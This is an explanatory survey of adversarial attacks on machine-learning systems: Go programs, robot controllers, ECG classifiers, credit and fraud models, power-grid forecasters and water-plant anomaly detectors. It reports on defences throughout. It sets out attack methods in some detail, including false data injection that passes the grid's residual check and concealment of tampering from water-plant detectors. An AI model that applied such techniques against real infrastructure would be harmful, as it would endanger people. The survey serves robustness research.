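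The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then added a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a second adversary against this protected version, with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won every game against the protected version playing without search. Against KataGo without the passing rule and with 4,096 visits of search, the second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games.

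This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's own. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. More search made KataGo lose less often, but with ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

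The adversary was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs, but it had found one weakness that KataGo's training had not corrected. In self-play, a program practices only against opponents that play much as it does, and they may never try to capture a large ring of stones.

People could also learn the adversary's method, and they transferred it to other programs far better than the adversary did. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would be almost certain to win. Other people used the method against several other leading programs. The adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo,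 neither of which it had trained on.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

- **Positional training.** This is the developers' own method, with more such positions added over time.
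- **Repeated adversarial training.** Over nine rounds, the team trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.
- **A different network.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and might therefore misjudge a large ring. The team trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

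They then trained new adversaries against each defended program, in most cases starting from an earlier adversary:

| Defended program | Visits per move | Games the new adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| Positional training, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Positional training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Positional training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 512 | 81% |
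| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows for the same program come from different adversaries, so they do not isolate the effect of search, which was often large. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the adversary with the 65% result won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. The adversary that won 81% against the program from the nine-round defence won 4% at 4,096 visits.

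All but one of these adversaries used some form of the ring attack. The exception, which won 91% of its games, got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo then needed to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position prohibited the move. The vision transformer also failed, so convolutional networks are not the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, though they did not test a program trained another way.

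The defences increased the computing power needed for attacks, and learning to beat any one adversary took little computing power. In the repeated training, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that a program might become fully robust if researchers could generate a large enough variety of attacks efficiently. The defences also made attacks harder for human players. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, Pelrine beat the December 2023 version in a game where the program used no search, but the method demands more precision as search increases and is difficult for people to learn.

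### Robots and safety limits

A robot's controller has to handle continuous readings and gravity, unlike a Go program, which chooses among a limited set of moves. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked a controller that had guided the four-legged robot ANYmal through difficult underground terrain in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. They trained an adversary to make the robot fall by sending it walking commands and adding errors to its estimate of its own orientation.

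The team kept both within limits that a robot might meet in the field. Without a further constraint, reinforcement learning produced attacks that jumped between the extremes at every moment, which real errors rarely do. The researchers therefore penalised large weights in the adversary's network, which made its output smoother. The resulting attacks destabilised the controller even on flat ground, in simulation and on the real robot.

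In a separate simulation with a simpler controller, the adversary could push the robot, but its sideways pushes could come from only one side. Retraining made the controller more robust to those pushes. A new adversary that could push from either side then toppled the robot, mostly by pushing from the side missing from the training.

Some controllers train under an explicit safety limit, such as a maximum speed or a boundary the robot must not cross. This is called safe reinforcement learning. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker knows nothing about the controller except what 20 recordings of safe runs reveal, but can practise in a similar environment. From these, the attacker trains three models: a surrogate policy *π̂*, a model *f* that predicts the next observation,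 and a score *ĉ* that is high when an observation does not resemble those in the safe recordings. At each step, the attack looks for the change that leads to the highest score:

$$\max_{|\delta_i| \leq \varepsilon} \; \hat{c}\left(f(o_t, \hat{\pi}(o_t + \delta))\right)$$

The attack uses PGD on the attacker's own models and sends only the finished observation to the real controller.

Fan and colleagues tried this on five simulated tasks. In one driving task, the attack raised the average number of steps over the speed limit from 0.01 to 11.93 per run, while the reward hardly changed (256.5 before, 246.7 after). An operator who monitored only the reward would have missed the violations. In 3 of the 15 combinations of task and budget, however, random changes of the same size did at least as much harm as the attack. Recordings of another safe controller for the same task usually worked about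 as well as recordings of the target.

The team also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. Its controller received 128 numbers that summarised the camera image, along with the robot's speed and rate of turning. When the attack altered these 130 numbers, the robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs. It stayed on the track in all 5 runs with random changes and all 20 runs without changes. Because the attack altered the numbers and not the scene in front of the camera, a real attacker would first have to break into the robot's software.

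### Defences for controllers

Fan and colleagues tested controllers that had undergone adversarial training. These controllers resisted random changes but not the new attack. In a simulated drone task, they committed 108 to 259 violations per run under attack, compared with 66 for the undefended controller. Training controllers with a penalty for reacting to small changes worked better. The best version reduced violations in a simulated car task from 97 to 0.8 per run, but controllers trained this way could perform worse in normal use.

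A margin of safety also helped. Simulated cars that had learned to drive more slowly had no violations at the two smaller attack budgets. At the largest budget, they had 29 to 68 violations per run, compared with 257 for a faster car.

Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, compared 192 combinations of policy, attack and defence in two simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft using 8 readings, and driving on a motorway using 25. They averaged the reward over several attack sizes and divided it by the reward without attack or defence, so a score of 1.0 means no loss of reward.

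| Task and training method | Attack | No defence | Average of last three readings | Detector that replaces suspicious readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, DQN | FGSM | 0.79 | 0.81 | −2.02 |
| Landing, SAC | PGD | 0.59 | 0.75 | −0.63 |
| Motorway, DQN | FGSM | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Motorway, SAC | PGD | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.17 |

Averaging recent readings helped the lander but nearly halved the reward of one motorway policy, which the attack had not harmed. The detector did far more damage in both tasks. A filter can harm a controller that needs up-to-date readings more than an attack does, so engineers also have to test defences when there is no attack.

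The motorway results are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. The attacks were small, and each was designed to disrupt the policy's immediate choice, with no planning over several steps. They were also designed without taking the defence into account, so an adaptive attack might defeat the averaging that protected the lander.

An attacker who can overwrite the commands that a policy sends to the motors can crash a vehicle even if its observations are protected. This is an attack on the software around the model, not an evasion attack. In *ASGARD*, Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) simulated it on a drone. When one of four commands was corrupt, an ordinary learned controller completed about 40% of missions, and one designed to withstand false sensor readings completed about 50%. Adding a small network that checks and corrects each command raised the completion rate to 95%. With all four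 commands corrupt, the rate with this network was 67%. Salehi and Pattabiraman assume that the attacker cannot tamper with the correcting network, and they have not yet tested it on a real drone.

### From Go to vehicles, drones and plants

The attack on KataGo worked against the actual program, and human players repeated it under normal playing conditions. The evidence on physical machines is more limited. Of the experiments described here, only those on ANYmal and the wheeled robot used hardware, and in both, the researchers altered the controller's inputs directly instead of deceiving its sensors from outside.

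Go also suits an attacker unusually well. The adversary may place a stone almost anywhere, has hundreds of moves in which to set a trap, and loses only a game if the trap fails. A driver trying to trick a self-driving car has a few seconds, must obey physics and may get hurt. Road users also mostly cooperate, which changes what counts as a failure. Anyone can stop a car that always brakes for pedestrians by standing in front of it, but braking then is not a defect. Gleave and colleagues chose purely competitive games for this reason.

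The opportunity to practise does carry over. Someone who buys a drone or a car may be able to copy its controller, run it in a simulator and train an adversary against it for as long as they like. An industrial plant is usually harder to copy, and an outsider has no legitimate way to influence it, so the attacker would first need access to its sensor readings or commands. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that recordings of normal operation could then replace a copy of the controller, although they did not test whether the attack still works when the real environment differs from the practice one.

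KataGo's record also gives engineers a reason not to rely on a controller's excellent average performance, or on its resistance to an attack it has already trained against. Engineers can train an adversary in their own simulator before release, and a new one after every fix, because attackers may adapt to the fix. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents attacked and defended a simulated car and humanoid robot over eight rounds. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the attackers had begun to target the new defence.

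## Medical and financial data, from 2018

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a series of voltages, so an attacker can alter it much as they would a controller's sensor readings. Smartwatches and implanted monitors produce far more ECGs than doctors could read, and neural networks can check them for irregular rhythms. Billing claims, loan applications and most patient records are stored as tables, whose fields often depend on each other.

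### Heart recordings

*Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on a network that had won a 2017 competition for detecting irregular heart rhythms. The network labels a recording as normal, atrial fibrillation, another rhythm or noise. Atrial fibrillation can lead to stroke, so a patient may miss treatment if the network wrongly labels their recording as normal. The team trained the network on 90% of a set of 8,528 recordings, which lasted from 9 to about 60 seconds, and it was about 88% accurate on the rest.

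Plain PGD produced traces with square steps that no heart would make. The team therefore smoothed the change, *θ*, before adding it to the recording:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \theta \circledast K_i$$

The symbol ⊛ stands for convolution, which here replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights *K<sub>i</sub>* follow bell curves of several widths. The attack computes its gradients through this smoothing, so the changes it finds still fool the network after they are smoothed.

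The attack changed the diagnosis of 74% of the recordings that the network had classified correctly. Two specialists then compared 250 altered recordings with their originals and judged that 246.5 pairs, on average, belonged to the same class. They could tell which recording was altered 62% of the time, compared with 95% when the recordings were altered with plain PGD and 50% expected from guessing. *ECGadv* (2019) describes a similar attack with a much smaller test, in which cardiologists gave every altered recording the same label as its original.

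The altered ECGs withstood random noise better than Carlini and Wagner's altered speech. Han and colleagues added noise to one of them 1,000 times and smoothed the results, and all 1,000 still fooled the network. But the attacker needed full knowledge of the model and the ability to edit the data. According to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), the researchers acknowledged that a hacker would find this hard to repeat on a real device.

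Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, tried it with hardware that injected a false signal into the sensor's readings. Such an attacker cannot know the next heartbeat in advance or time the signal exactly. The team therefore looked for one short pulse, *p*, that would work on any heartbeat *b* and at any time shift *s*:

$$\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{b,s}\left[\log P(y_t \mid b + T_s(p))\right] - \lambda \sum_f \left|M(f)\, F_p(f)\right|$$

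The first term rewards pulses that make the classifier output the false label *y<sub>t</sub>* after the shift *T<sub>s</sub>*. In the second term, *F<sub>p</sub>*(*f*) is the pulse's strength at frequency *f*, and *M*(*f*) is 1 for frequencies the monitor filters out and 0 for the others. The second term keeps the attack from relying on parts of the pulse that would never reach the classifier.

The pulse succeeded up to 65.4% of the time in software, but only 3 to 5 times in 40 attempts with the hardware. Whether a few false beats in two minutes would change a patient's treatment depends on how doctors use the classifier's output.

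Ono and colleagues also considered who might carry out such an attack. A patient might hide an irregular rhythm to avoid the cost of treatment, and hospital staff might fake one to charge for unnecessary procedures. Insurers may have more money at stake, but unlike patients and staff, they would need an accomplice to handle the device.

### The billing argument

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known case for taking such insiders seriously. In the United States, the codes that a clinic records for a visit determine what the insurer pays. Clinics want to maximise these payments, while insurers want to minimise them and increasingly use machine learning to screen claims. A clinic therefore has a reason to influence the model's output, and it can try to do so because it writes the claims that the model screens.

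Clinics already practice "upcoding", which means billing for a more expensive service than they provided. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, cites a finding that some doctors billed the highest permitted amount more than 90% of the time, and suggests that upcoding is arguably already an attack on reimbursement algorithms.

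Some manipulation involves no false statement. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues describe advice on the website of the Endocrine Society, a medical association, about billing for patients with obesity. Insurers were likely to reject claims that combined obesity with metabolic syndrome, so the website recommended that doctors bill instead for the specific diseases that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim is true, and the patient may well deserve the treatment, so it is debatable whether the insurer's model makes a mistake by approving the claim.

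Finlayson and colleagues expected clinics to go further and use software to search for the combinations of codes that pay best or are least likely to lead to a refusal. A clinic could do this without a copy of the insurer's model by submitting many claims and learning which ones the insurer rejects, much as a spammer learns from test messages.

The argument establishes a motive and an opportunity for adversarial attacks, but not that anyone has carried one out. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that advanced adversarial attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context". The later medical studies described here are experiments, and none documents a clinic or patient using a calculated attack. Clinics that can raise their income by choosing billing codes from experience may have little need for one.

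Finlayson and colleagues proposed storing a digital fingerprint of medical data at the moment of capture, so that investigators could detect later changes. This would expose an edited ECG file, but not a false signal that enters through the sensor, as in Ono and colleagues' experiment, or a doctor's choice of codes.

### What an attacker can change in a table

A billing claim is one row in a table, and so is a loan application or a card payment. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a systematic review of 53 studies, describe three kinds of limit on changes to such a row:

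- **Fields the attacker cannot change.** Applicants can misstate their income, but they cannot edit their date of birth or the records of a credit bureau.
- **Permitted values.** Age must be a whole number within a plausible range, and a loan's purpose must come from a fixed list.
- **Ties between fields.** Total debt must equal the sum of the separate debts, for example.

Mixing categories and numbers in the same data also makes the usual perturbation budgets awkward to apply. Software often represents a category as a row of zeros with a single one, so "second of three options" becomes 0, 1, 0. Switching to another option always changes two of these numbers by a full unit, whereas income can change by any amount. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single limit on overall distance therefore either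 rules out most changes of category or allows very large changes to numerical fields.

As with text, a small change to the input can alter the right answer. A lender may be correct to refuse an applicant whose status changes from "employed" to "unemployed".

### A loan application

Suppose someone asks to borrow €10,000 over 36 months at 12% a year, or 1% a month. The monthly instalment follows from the amount *A*, the monthly rate *r* and the number of months *n*:

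$$\text{instalment} = A \cdot \frac{r(1+r)^n}{(1+r)^n - 1}$$

This gives €332. An invented lender computes a risk score and refuses any application that scores above zero:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{instalment}}{100} + \frac{A}{5{,}000} - \frac{\text{income}}{20{,}000} - 3$$

The 3 reflects the applicant's credit record, which the applicant cannot change. The lender adds 1.5 to the score for a 60-month loan. This applicant earns €40,000 and will default on any of the loans below, so approving one would be a mistake.

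| Application | Amount | Months | Instalment | Stated income | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | €10,000 | 36 | €332 | €40,000 | 0.32 | Refused |
| Lower instalment only | €10,000 | 36 | €292 | €40,000 | −0.08 | Impossible |
| Longer loan | €10,000 | 60 | €222 | €40,000 | 0.72 | Refused |
| Smaller loan | €9,300 | 36 | €309 | €40,000 | −0.05 | Approved |
| Overstated income | €10,000 | 36 | €332 | €47,000 | −0.03 | Approved if unchecked |

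An attack that treats the fields as independent, like pixels, can lower the instalment by €40. The model would approve the altered form, but no such loan exists, and a lender that recalculates the instalment would reject the form before it reached the model.

The other changes are consistent with the formula. A longer loan reduces the instalment, but the addition for 60 months outweighs the benefit. Asking for €700 less works because it lowers both the amount and the instalment, but the applicant has to do without that money. Overstating income has no drawback for the applicant unless the lender asks for proof.

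### Success with and without realistic limits

To follow such rules, an attack has to apply them while it searches. One method, CAPGD, adapts PGD by subtracting a penalty for each broken rule *ω<sub>i</sub>* from the loss that it maximises:

$$L(\theta, x, y) - \sum_i \text{penalty}(x, \omega_i)$$

After each step, it also repairs the record, for instance by recalculating the instalment.

In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) used data from the lending platform Lending Club to measure the effect of enforcing the rules during an attack. They first ran CAPGD without the rules and discarded every impossible record afterwards, which left an average of only 3.7 successful attacks. When they enforced the instalment formula during the attack and allowed changes only to fields that a borrower controls, CAPGD produced 2,832.3 valid successes with the same budget, equal to about a tenth of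 the loans set aside for testing. A bank that relied on the first figure would have concluded that its model was almost impossible to fool.

On a set of online payments, enforcing valid values during the attack also increased the number of successful attacks that produced valid records, but letting the attack change only the fields that a fraudster controls greatly reduced that number. A bank therefore needs to know both which records are possible and which fields a customer can influence.

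Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, published in November, found a similar pattern on network traffic. They tested CatBoost, a model that combines decision trees, on 1,000 records with four fields each:

| Attack | Predictions changed | After discounting unrealistic records |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, no rules | 81.8% | 0.12% |
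| HopSkipJump, with valid values restored afterwards | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| A2PM, designed for tables | 89.2% | 89.2% |

HopSkipJump, an attack from image research, put values as high as 247,739 into fields that can hold only 0 or 1. Silva and colleagues give each model a robustness score out of 100. In the worst case, CatBoost scored 73 ("robust") against unconstrained attacks and 13 ("not robust") against attacks suited to tables. Their checks covered permitted values and the size of changes but not relationships between fields, so the 89.2% may include traffic that no computer could send.

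Much of the earlier research is hard to interpret for the same reason. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 28 accounted for ties between fields, and only 13 of those also accounted for the other two kinds of limit. Five studies concerned finance. One study of credit scoring measured success by the money the bank lost, but nearly all the others counted only the model's errors.

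Even recent studies often leave out a lender's safeguards outside the model. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) tested loans between private individuals and restricted which fields the attacks could change. It acknowledges that the attacks did not fully reflect what is feasible, what borrowers stand to gain, or how lenders verify applications. A lender that asked for payslips would catch the overstated income in the worked example without changing the model.

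### Which models held up

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked several kinds of model on Lending Club data with 28 fields and 9 rules. Their attacker, who knew everything about the model, ran CAPGD first. Where that failed, the attacker switched to a slower evolutionary search, which keeps and recombines the most promising altered records.

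| Model | Correct answers under attack |
|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 8.5% |
| TabICL | 10.2% |
| STG | 52.6% |
| STG after adversarial training | 81.5% |

STG is a neural network that learns which fields to use. TabPFNv2 and TabICL are foundation models for tables, trained in advance on many synthetic tables. The percentages cover only records from one of the two classes. A model can score well on one class by assigning every record to it, as a lender would catch 100% of bad loans by refusing every applicant, so the percentages do not show whether adversarial training made STG worse on the other class.

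Djilani and colleagues also attacked models that predict whether patients in intensive care will survive. Each patient record had 186 fields and had to satisfy 31 rules. Small changes that followed the rules again reduced accuracy significantly. A doctor might still find the altered records implausible, and it is less clear who would gain from a wrong survival forecast than from a wrongly approved loan.

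In Zeng and colleagues' tests, adversarial training was also the strongest defence. Pulling extreme values back into the normal range was unreliable, because an attack can succeed without them. No type of model was consistently the most robust. When Zeng and colleagues used gradient-free attacks on a neural network, the tree-based model XGBoost and a combination of models, their robustness ranking depended on whether impossible records were discarded.

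Tree-based models are common in finance and have no useful gradients, so CAPGD cannot attack them directly, but an attacker can compute the attack on a surrogate model instead. Djilani and colleagues found that attacks computed on foundation models transferred to XGBoost and another tree-based model, and to a lesser extent to neural networks. Foundation models are convenient surrogates because they need little data about the task.

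### Corrupting the examples a model is shown

A foundation model for tables can make predictions for a bank or hospital without being trained on its data. The user gives the model a new case and some labelled past cases, called the context, and the model uses the context to predict the new case's label. An attacker can therefore alter the new case, which is evasion, or tamper with the context, which resembles poisoning.

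In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, also published in November, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) compared the two on network traffic. They gave TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL 2,000 labelled examples each. In 10 of these, they set certain fields to an unusual value and labelled the examples harmless. When malicious traffic later contained the same value in those fields, TabPFN-2.5 classified it as harmless 95.9% of the time on one dataset, and TabICL 99.7% of the time. Both models remained more than 99% accurate on ordinary traffic, so routine accuracy tests would not have revealed the tampering.

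XGBoost was unaffected, but only because the team had trained it on clean data. Other researchers have planted similar triggers in XGBoost by corrupting its training data. The team's tampering was also easy to spot, since the main version set fields to 10 standard deviations above their average. A subtler attacker, who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled examples to include, caused no systematic loss of accuracy, even when choosing a fifth of the context.

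For the evasion tests, Nassiri and colleagues did not change the context and trained a surrogate on each model's outputs. The resulting attacks worked on both XGBoost and the foundation models. On one dataset, the largest changes altered 64.7% of XGBoost's correct predictions, compared with 26.1% for random changes of the same size. On the other, random changes caused TabICL to make errors almost as often as calculated ones did, which suggests that much of the attack's apparent success there came from the model's general sensitivity to input changes. The attacks could change every field freely, and the results may not carry over to real traffic, let alone to loans or patient records.

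The two weaknesses need separate protection. A bank that used such a model would have to control who can add or relabel the past cases in the model's context, but this would not stop an applicant from asking for €700 less.

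## Power grids, industrial plants and weather forecasts, from 2018

Physical laws tie together the sensor readings in a power grid or water plant, just as a lender's formulas tie together the fields of a loan application. Operators can use learned models to forecast demand, prices and weather, to recognise faults, and to flag abnormal readings. These models usually inform a decision, such as which power stations to start or whether to inspect a pump, rather than moving equipment as a learned controller does. An attack on them then does harm only if it changes that decision.

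### The first experiments on power systems

In *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?* (2018), Chen, Tan and Deka attacked a fault classifier and a forecasting model. The review *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023) credits them with being the first to raise the question.

The classifier sorted voltage signals into normal ones and three kinds of disturbance. The attacker trained a surrogate model and used a single gradient step on it to change only the input values that most affected the loss. Small changes to 40% of the values reduced the classifier's accuracy from 97.5% to 67.5%. The classifier labelled some disturbances as normal, although a technician would still have recognised them.

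The forecasting model predicted the energy use of a simulated 12-storey office building in Seattle. Here the attacker changed a tenth of the inputs:

| Average change in temperature settings | Average change in occupancy | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.29% |
| 0.35% | 2.44% | 25.90% |
| 1.07% | 6.94% | 31.55% |
| 1.86% | 12.36% | 55.37% |

In practice, an attacker would need access to the building's own data, and a wrong forecast for one building would mostly waste energy. Forecasts for a whole country matter more, and they rely on data from outside sources.

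### From a false temperature to a power cut

Electricity demand depends heavily on the weather, and grid operators often get temperature forecasts from an online service. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, assumed that an attacker could alter these temperatures but nothing else. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\tilde{T}} \; \gamma f(\tilde{T}, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\tilde{T}_i - T_i| \leq \varepsilon$$

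where *f* is the demand forecast, *T* the true temperature inputs, *T̃* the altered ones, and *x* the remaining inputs, such as past demand. Setting *γ* to 1 lowers the forecast, and setting it to −1 raises it.

Chen and colleagues tried two black-box methods. In the first, the attacker trained a surrogate on historical data. In the second, the attacker queried the real model and estimated each entry of the gradient by moving one temperature up and down by a small amount *h*:

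$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial T_i} \approx \frac{f(T_i + h) - f(T_i - h)}{2h}$$

They tested both on Swiss demand data, with temperature changes of at most 4°F (2.2°C):

| Forecasting model | Error without attack | Error with surrogate | Error with queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

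Large power stations take hours to start, so an operator decides a day ahead which ones to run. Suppose demand will peak at 9,000 megawatts (MW), and the operator schedules 3% more capacity than the forecast peak, or 9,270 MW if the forecast is correct. If an attacker lowers the forecast by 1,000 MW, the operator schedules only 8,240 MW, 760 MW less than peak demand. An operator who cannot find more power in time has to disconnect some customers, which is called load shedding.

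Chen and colleagues simulated ten weeks of such decisions, with the same 3% reserve. When the attacker lowered the forecasts, the operator had to shed load on 27% of days with the surrogate method and 31% with the query method. When the attacker raised them, the operator ran more generators than necessary, which only added expense. On the worst days, the extra cost equalled that of four or five hours of normal operation.

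These figures probably overstate the risk to a real grid. The simulation treated all Swiss demand as a single load served by seven generators. Its operator could not import power, start other plants during the day, or correct the schedule as the true temperature became clear. The surrogate was also trained on the same data as the real model. But the simulation ignored the limits of power lines, and Chen and colleagues expected further constraints to make the effects worse.

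A grid has less room for error while it is recovering from a blackout. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, altered only the few weather inputs that most influenced a demand forecast, then used the distorted forecast to plan how a simulated local network would reconnect its customers. Some steps of the plan became impossible because the available generators could not match the actual demand or change their output fast enough.

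### False data injection

A control centre cannot measure everything it needs to know about a grid. It estimates the grid's state, *x*, such as the voltage angle at each node, from a larger number of measurements, *z*. In the simplest model,

$$z = Hx + e$$

where the matrix *H* follows from the grid's layout and *e* is measurement error. Software finds the state *x̂* that fits the measurements best and computes the residual, ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖, which is the size of the disagreement that remains. If one meter is faulty, its reading will not fit the others, and the residual will be large.

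As Li, Yang and colleagues (2020) explain in *ConAML*, researchers discovered in 2009 that an attacker who knows *H* can get past this check. The attacker picks a false shift in the state, *c*, and adds *Hc* to the measurements. The estimate moves to *x̂* + *c*, but the disagreement is the same as before:

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

This attack is called false data injection, and it does not involve machine learning. Researchers then trained neural networks to recognise the false data by other patterns, so an attacker now has to fool the network, pass the residual check, and still mislead the operator as intended.

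A plain gradient attack considers only the network. Li and colleagues give the example of three current meters, where the first must equal the sum of the other two. Suppose the true currents are 130, 90 and 40 amperes, and the second line can safely carry only 80. An attacker hides the overload by reporting 100, 60 and 40, which add up correctly. An invented detector gives these readings a score of 0.9 and raises an alarm above zero. Its score falls by 0.2 for each ampere added to the first meter and by 0.3 for each added to the third, but rises by 0.1 for each added to the second. The attacker now changes each reading by up to 2 amperes:

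| Readings sent | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Meter 3 | Add up? | Detector score | Overload hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First false version | 100 | 60 | 40 | Yes | 0.9 | Yes |
| After a plain gradient step | 102 | 58 | 42 | No | −0.3 | Yes |
| After a consistent step | 102 | 60 | 42 | Yes | −0.1 | Yes |
| Truth | 130 | 90 | 40 | Yes | −2.1 | No |

The gradient step lowers the score most but produces physically impossible currents. Leaving the second meter's reading unchanged lowers the score less, but still enough. Sending the true readings would also satisfy both checks but defeat the purpose of the attack.

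Li and colleagues' method applies the physical rules at each step. It uses the gradient to change as many readings as can vary freely, then calculates the rest from them. The attack in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) also needs restrictions, because evading the neural detector does not guarantee passing the residual check.

Li and colleagues tested their method on a simulated grid with 46 measurements. The attacker could read and change 10, 13 or 15 of them and knew the physical rules that connected them. Without access to the detector, the attacker used a surrogate trained on separate data. To allow for the readings it could not see, the attack looked for a change that worked across many plausible values of them. The detector had been 98.3% accurate overall, and its accuracy on the false data was as follows:

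| What the attacker knew | 10 measurements | 13 measurements | 15 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector and all 46 readings | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The detector and the controlled readings | 0% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Only the controlled readings | 14.4% | 4.3% | 28.1% |

Controlling more meters did not always help the attacker, because each additional meter can add rules the attack must satisfy. The attacks took less than half a second to compute, while grid control systems typically collect new readings every 2 to 4 seconds.

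For comparison, the team tried a method from *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019), which uses a neural network to make false readings look normal. These readings fooled the grid's learned detector every time, but more than 90% of them broke the physical rules. The residual check would have removed those, leaving a success rate below 10%.

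Li and colleagues used the size of the false data as a measure of its physical effect. They did not simulate how an operator would respond, so the experiment shows that large errors can get past both checks, but not that those errors would damage a grid.

The equation *z* = *Hx* + *e* is also a simplification, because the relationship between state and measurements in a real alternating-current grid is nonlinear. The nonlinearity makes consistent false data harder to construct, but not impossible. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, built false measurements that follow the nonlinear equations, and conclude that grids need defences besides consistency checks. *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (2026) describes an even stricter test for a learned state estimator, in which the attack must also reproduce the usual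 pattern of residuals.

### Anomaly detectors in water systems

Water plants have fewer exact equations of this kind to check readings against, but the readings must still be consistent with each other. Li and colleagues also attacked a detector for SWaT, a small working water treatment plant built for research. The plant's flow readings must satisfy inequalities. For example, a meter cannot show more water than one upstream of it.

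The detector had been 97.2% accurate overall, but a black-box attacker who controlled 2, 5 or 7 flow meters reduced its accuracy on false readings to between 1% and 2.3%. However, the team had trained the detector to recognise random noise added to normal readings. A detector trained to recognise actual interference with the plant might have been harder to fool.

Erba and colleagues provide better evidence, from water distribution instead of treatment. Their targets were detectors that learn only from normal operation, since few plants have recordings of real attacks. A neural network learns to reproduce normal sensor readings. When the readings are abnormal, it reproduces them poorly, and the detector raises an alarm if the average squared error exceeds a threshold *θ*:

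$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2 > \theta$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the reading of sensor *i*, and *x̂<sub>i</sub>* is the network's reproduction of it.

The attacker has already interfered with the plant, for instance by switching a pump, and now wants to hide the consequences. In the white-box attack, the attacker finds the sensor with the largest error, tries other values from that sensor's normal range, and keeps any value that reduces the error. In the black-box attack, the attacker records normal traffic, trains a similar network on it, passes the abnormal readings through this network, and sends the normal-looking output to the control room.

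The team used data from 82 sensors in one part of WADI, a water distribution testbed in Singapore. The detector originally caught 68% of the abnormal readings. A white-box attacker who controlled four sensors reduced this to 12%. A black-box attacker who controlled the sensors attached to one of the plant's control computers reduced it to 36%, or to 45% when the attacker could not read any other sensors.

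A cruder attack replays old sensor recordings. This worked very well when the attacker controlled every sensor. On a simulated water network with 43 sensors, however, an attacker who controlled fewer than about 40 set off more alarms by replaying recordings than by leaving the readings alone. A tank level recorded yesterday may be normal in itself but inconsistent with today's flow.

Erba and colleagues also ran the attacks live on the testbed, with control of all the sensors. They interfered with the equipment in five ways, and the detector noticed four of them. When they concealed the interference, it noticed none. The black-box method needed about 5 milliseconds for each set of readings, which arrived every 10 seconds.

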